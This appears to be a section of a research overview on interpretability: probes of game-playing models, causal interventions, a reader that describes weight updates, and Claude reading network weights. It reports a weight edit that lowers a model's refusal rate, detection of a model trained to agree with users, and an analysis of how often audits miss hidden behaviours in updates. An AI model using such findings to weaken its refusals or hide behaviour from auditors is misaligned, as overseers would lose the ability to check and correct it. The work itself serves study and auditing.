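Riveland and Pouget also trained a decoder to produce an instruction from the network's activity during a task. Then they gave the network a task with feedback on its responses but no instruction. They kept its weights fixed and adjusted only the numbers that would normally come from the language model, until the network responded correctly. The decoder turned the resulting activity into a sentence, which another network could use to perform the task.

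This is a stronger test than a decoder's score, because the sentence has to contain enough information for another network to act on. It still doesn't prove that the first network's responses depend on the activity that the decoder reads. Testing that would require changing the activity during the task.

### Probes of a game-playing language model

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed language models that play a text game in which they are instructed to do household chores, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. Before the agent carried out an action, the researchers recorded the model's activity at the last token of the action's text. They trained linear probes on this activity to predict the action's effects, such as whether the agent would be holding the target object or whether the object would be hot.

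The main difficulty is that a probe might succeed by reading the action's wording instead of anything the model has worked out, since "heat the cup" usually produces a hot cup. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on actions for which the same wording had led to different outcomes in the same game. For example, taking a cup fails if the cup is somewhere else.

The table shows accuracy on these cases in unseen games, averaged so that guessing scores about 50%.

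| What the probe receives | Is the object held? | Is it in the named container? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the action | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Text of the goal, history and action | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Activity of a network with random weights | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Activity of Qwen2.5-3B before any training on the game | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Activity after training on demonstrations | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Activity after EVOKE training | 98.4% | 97.9% |

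The text-only probes counted words and pairs of words, so the second row shows how well a probe can score using simple features of the input. The random network shows that even a network that has learned nothing preserves some information. In a further control, the researchers gave each type of action an arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict it. The probe scored 56.9% and 60.2%, so memorising types of action can't explain scores near 98%.

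These comparisons match a condition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) for claiming that a network has a "world model". The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would reveal the same facts. Otherwise the information was already easy to find in the data, and the network may only have preserved it.

The network could evidently work out the consequences of actions before it had played the game. Without the result for the original model, the 98.4% after EVOKE training could have seemed to be due to that training. To show that an instruction has taught a network a fact, researchers therefore need to probe the same network before the instruction is given.

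Better performance after training isn't proof of new knowledge either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained language models on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards. In one experiment they also replaced every question with random tokens. When they kept a short instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a model that began at 20.5% on real test questions reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics to learn, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. The best run shows how much a model can improve without being taught any answers, but it is a poor guide to the typical run.

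Mao and colleagues propose this kind of training as an alternative to ordinary probes. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it may learn the task from them, whereas a random reward can't reveal which answers are right. The drawback is that the training changes the model, so it measures what the model could easily become able to do rather than what it uses now.

### Why a successful probe doesn't prove use

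In Guo and colleagues' experiment, models with almost identical probe scores played very differently. The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The last column shows results from a test of 812 pairs of goals. Both goals in a pair start from the same situation but require different actions, and the model must choose correctly for both. The last column's figures for the bottom two rows are derived from the differences that the researchers report.

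| Version | Probe accuracy, object held | Success in unseen games | Goal pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 98.8% | 60.4% | 19.5% |
| Then trained to imitate good actions under several goals | 98.3% | 84.3% | 43.6% |
| Trained to rank actions under several goals (EVOKE) | 98.4% | 91.8% | 46.8% |

The original model is an even clearer case because it had the same information about consequences but succeeded only 8.2% of the time on average in unseen games, even when prompted to reason before acting.

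The model trained on demonstrations often chose the action that suited the other goal in the pair. Guo and colleagues call this a habitual error, because the model takes the usual next step for the situation regardless of the instruction. These errors made up about 23% of its decisions, compared with 6.4% for EVOKE.

EVOKE reduces them by showing the model the same situation under different goals. At a checkout page, a shopper who wants to buy now should place the order, while one who wants to change the selection should return to the cart. A program tries the candidate actions, and a larger language model judges which outcomes serve each goal. Training then makes the good actions more probable than the tempting wrong ones. A model that ignored the goal couldn't rank the actions correctly in both cases.

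The goal pairs show that EVOKE's choices depend more on the instruction, but not that they depend on the information the probes found. A model could learn that "hot" goes with the microwave and choose correctly without using its prediction that the cup will become hot. Even after EVOKE training, the model solved fewer than half of the pairs, although a probe could predict the consequences almost perfectly.

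Guo and colleagues changed the goals but not the model's internal activity. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, describe a method that would provide the missing evidence:

1. Train a probe to predict a fact from the network's activity.
2. While the network is working, change its activity in small steps until the probe gives the opposite answer.
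3. Pass the altered activity through the rest of the network and see whether its decision changes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated cars that had learned to cross a junction, with collisions in less than 1% of runs by the end of training. When they blinded one of two cars to nearby traffic, 14% of trials ended in a collision. A probe had learned to detect from a car's internal activity whether another car was also next to the junction. The researchers could prevent collisions by using the probe to write the true state of the road into the blinded car's activity. The car's decisions therefore depended on activity that represents other cars.

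In the household game, researchers could replace the activity representing "the cup will be hot" with the activity representing "the cup will be cold" just before the agent chooses. If the agent then stopped choosing the microwave when its goal was to heat the cup, but still chose it when its goal was to store the cup there, this would be good evidence that it used the prediction.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons both represent "yellow is deadly", but the probe reads only one and the agent's decision depends on the other. Changing the first neuron reverses the probe's answer but not the agent's behaviour, even though the agent uses the fact. Tucker and colleagues reduce this risk by randomly hiding parts of the activity while training the probe, so that it has to rely on every place the fact appears. In an image classifier, editing the activity to encode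 whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle raised accuracy from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary linear probe and to 54% with a probe trained this way. For the cars, hiding parts of the activity made no significant difference.

A successful intervention doesn't rule out other causes either. If yellow squares were always large in training, the activity for "deadly" and "large" may overlap, so changing one could also change the other. The agent may also avoid yellow partly because it has learned a safe route that happens to pass no yellow squares. None of these studies rules out every alternative explanation for a language model.

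### Describing a weight update in words

A probe can only test for a fact that someone has already thought of. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) presents a more ambitious system, designed to take a weight update and describe in words what the model has learned.

The Reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B, the model whose updates it will describe. To make training material, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-14B on eight examples of a single fact or a single behaviour. They kept only the cases where the fine-tuning had worked. For each one, they saved the weight update Δθ, then trained the Reader to maximise

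log p(description | question, θ_R + Δθ)

where θ_R stands for the Reader's own weights. The program adds the update to the Reader temporarily, prompts it to say what has changed, and compares its answer with the correct description. Only θ_R changes in training. The question gives no clue to the subject, and the Reader never sees the eight examples, so the update is its only source of information about the particular case.

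The Reader trained on 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. To discourage invented descriptions, the researchers included some training cases with no update or one made of random noise, where the correct response was that nothing had been learned. The Reader's training loss in these cases fell quickly, but the researchers don't report how often it invents a change when it writes freely.

The test used 200 new updates, 100 for facts and 100 for behaviours, and the Reader wrote 100 descriptions of each update. A language model judged whether a description contained the complete fact or behaviour. At least one of the 100 descriptions was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. This measure, Pass@100, is very lenient, since the Reader would pass 63% of the time if every description had a 1% chance of being right. The results mean that between 2 and 200 of the 10,000 descriptions for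 facts were right, and between 16 and 1,600 of the 10,000 for behaviours.

The measure is also useful only if someone can pick out the right description. The judge knew the answer, but a person inspecting an unfamiliar update would have 100 descriptions and no way to tell from the Reader's output which one to believe. Some of the successes may also be due to chance, since the Reader has 100 tries at guessing a common behaviour. Measuring Pass@100 with the wrong update would show how many successes depend on the right one, but the researchers don't report this.

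They did test swapped updates in another way, by measuring the probability the Reader assigned to the correct description when it had the matching update, no update, or an update for another fact or behaviour. Compared with no update, the matching one lowered the loss by 0.223 per token, and the wrong one by 0.097. So about 44% of the benefit came from having any real update of the same type.

The remaining difference of 0.126 is evidence that the Reader extracts something specific. On average, each token of the correct description is about 13% more probable with the matching update than with the wrong one. Over 20 tokens, that would make the whole description about 12 times as probable. This may be enough to help choose between two known candidates, but the Reader rarely finds the description by itself.

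The task was demanding because many of the facts came from difficult science and mathematics questions, and the judge rejected any answer that left out the subject or a necessary condition. It was easier than real inspection in one respect, because each update contained one fact or behaviour, while ordinary training changes thousands of things at once. The Reader's weights also have the same layout as Qwen3-14B's, so a different model would need its own reader.

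In two earlier studies, the fine-tuned model describes its own change using an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the adapter to describe how an update affects behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, study such descriptions across several models. The Imprint Reader is instead a separate, fully trained model to which the update is added. Chen and colleagues object that earlier methods work only in narrow, specially constructed domains and readily invent descriptions for updates that contain no information. But they didn't test those methods on their own 200 updates, so their low scores don't show which approach is better.

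### From a description to a weight update

Chen and colleagues also use the Reader in reverse. They give it a sentence such as "The update taught me to refuse unsafe or dangerous requests" and calculate which changes to its weights would make that sentence more likely. They then use the result to edit the original Qwen3-14B, so they can update the model from an instruction without any examples of the task.

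One experiment used the calculation to choose 0.5% of the rows in the model's weight matrices and set them to zero. Before the change, the model refused 57.9% of 1,253 harmful requests. Afterward, it refused 64.1% when the sentence described maintaining safety and 55.4% when it described relaxing refusals. Calculations on the original model instead of the trained Reader didn't separate the two sentences in this way, so the Reader had apparently learned something about how descriptions relate to weights.

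In another, they edited the model to use software tools better. Its overall score rose from 41.69% to 44.60%, compared with 42.75% when the description was in the prompt. But an edit based on a vague sentence about becoming better at using tools raised the score to 43.68%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the description's details. Similarly, shuffled cards preserved most of the gain in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

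### A language model that reads weights directly

Instead of training a special reader, researchers can show the weights to a general-purpose language model. Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could name the game for each of four small game-playing networks this way. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, replicated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. He trained new networks, fixed the grading rules in advance, repeated most tests several times and included untrained networks as controls. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks.

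The table shows its results on the trained ones.

| What Claude had to identify | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Atari game | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| Simple control task, first version | 7 of 20 | LunarLander |
| Simple control task, second version | 6 of 20 | A multi-agent benchmark |
| Shape drawn by an image generator | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
| Language of a text model's training data | 5 of 15 | English |
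| Part of a text model that copies repeated patterns | 15 of 15 | – |
| Which of two models agrees with users' suggestions | 6 of 6 | – |

Each Atari network had 13,586 weights and received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a picture. Claude found which bytes had unusually large weights and which actions the output favoured. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, every action that moved up had a positive bias, and Claude identified the game in all five attempts. For Pong and Breakout, it matched the important bytes to published maps of the console's memory that it had learned in training. Kundu counts finding the important bytes as reading the weights, but naming them as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes but recalled no matching map, and failed in all five attempts.

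The control tasks show how a model can rely on a prior guess instead of reading the network. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to give every network the same shape, but mistakenly chose the shape of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, counting extra copies with rearranged units. Its confidence averaged about 82% even when it was wrong. Its apparently perfect score on the real LunarLander network is therefore no evidence that it read the network.

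A second version used a shape that Kundu believed no standard control task had, but it matched another benchmark. Claude wrongly named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts, relying on the familiar shape even though the weights contained evidence of the correct task each time. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs might be unused and identified the task correctly. In one of these, it reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and identified a task with six inputs.

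Claude was generally better at identifying what a network computes than what data it learned from. This difference also appeared within individual text models. By multiplying weight matrices and looking for a known type of circuit, Claude always found the component that does most to copy repeated patterns. But it answered "English" for all three training languages, including Python code and romanised Japanese.

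In the last row, Claude compared pairs of language models, one trained to give correct answers and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. It identified which was which from their weights in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. Claude's six attempts covered only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Claude also had the models' vocabulary, which let it check how strongly each model copied answer labels such as A or B. When it could also see which words the models attended to, it named a component that attended to the user's suggestion much more in the model that agreed with users, and Kundu confirmed this on 200 new prompts.

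These networks were all trained on rewards or examples rather than instructions, so the study shows what a language model can find in a network's weights, but not whether it can recover an instruction that shaped them.

### When a repair works without an explanation

Kundu also gave Claude two game-playing networks that always failed and let it edit their weights once, without testing the result. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Claude correctly diagnosed that the network always pushed right, and each of its five edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%.

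This success is weaker evidence that Claude understood the network than it seems, because the edits mostly ignored what the network had learned. Claude used one unit to detect the car's direction, made the car push the same way, and overrode or disconnected the other units, a solution it already knew. The edits show that Claude could write a working controller in weights, but they don't show how the old one worked. Tucker and colleagues' intervention is more informative about a network because it changes one fact and leaves the rest of the decision to the network.

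The other network controlled a LunarLander craft that hovered and never landed. In all five attempts, Claude said that the network kept vertical speed at zero and barely responded to height, and Kundu confirmed this. But no attempt identified the cause, a training reward that did not penalise hovering but penalised coming to rest as much as a crash. Claude could not have known this from the prompt, and more than one reward or instruction could have produced the same behaviour. An accurate description of what a network does may therefore not show what its trainers told it to do.

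### Checking a known instruction and finding an unknown one

A developer who knows the instruction can check whether the model has learned it. If the instruction was "yellow squares kill", the developer can probe the model for that fact before and after training, with text-only and random-weight baselines. The developer can also train a similar model with "green squares kill" and check that the probe and the behaviour change accordingly. With a suitable reader, the developer could compare how probable each sentence becomes with each weight update. The developer could then intervene on the model's activity to test whether the fact affects its moves.

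Together, these checks could show that the model contains the fact, that the message put it there, and that some decisions depend on it. No published study discussed here carries out all of them for a single written instruction. Even if every check succeeded, the developer couldn't conclude that the instruction was the only cause of the behaviour. As with the removal test, the evidence would be strongest for an arbitrary fact.

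An auditor who doesn't know the instruction is in a much weaker position. The auditor could collect 100 descriptions from a system like the Imprint Reader and test each one against the model's behaviour. If the tests were perfect, the auditor would find the right behaviour for 16% of updates and the right fact for 2%. A narrower question is easier, as when Claude had to decide which of two models agreed with users, but someone has to suspect the behaviour before they can ask about it.

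The auditor would learn very little from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an update contains a hidden behaviour, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. The Reader misses 84% of hidden behaviours, so after an unsuccessful search the chance is still 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.50), or about 46%. For a hidden fact, the chance would fall only from 50% to 49%.
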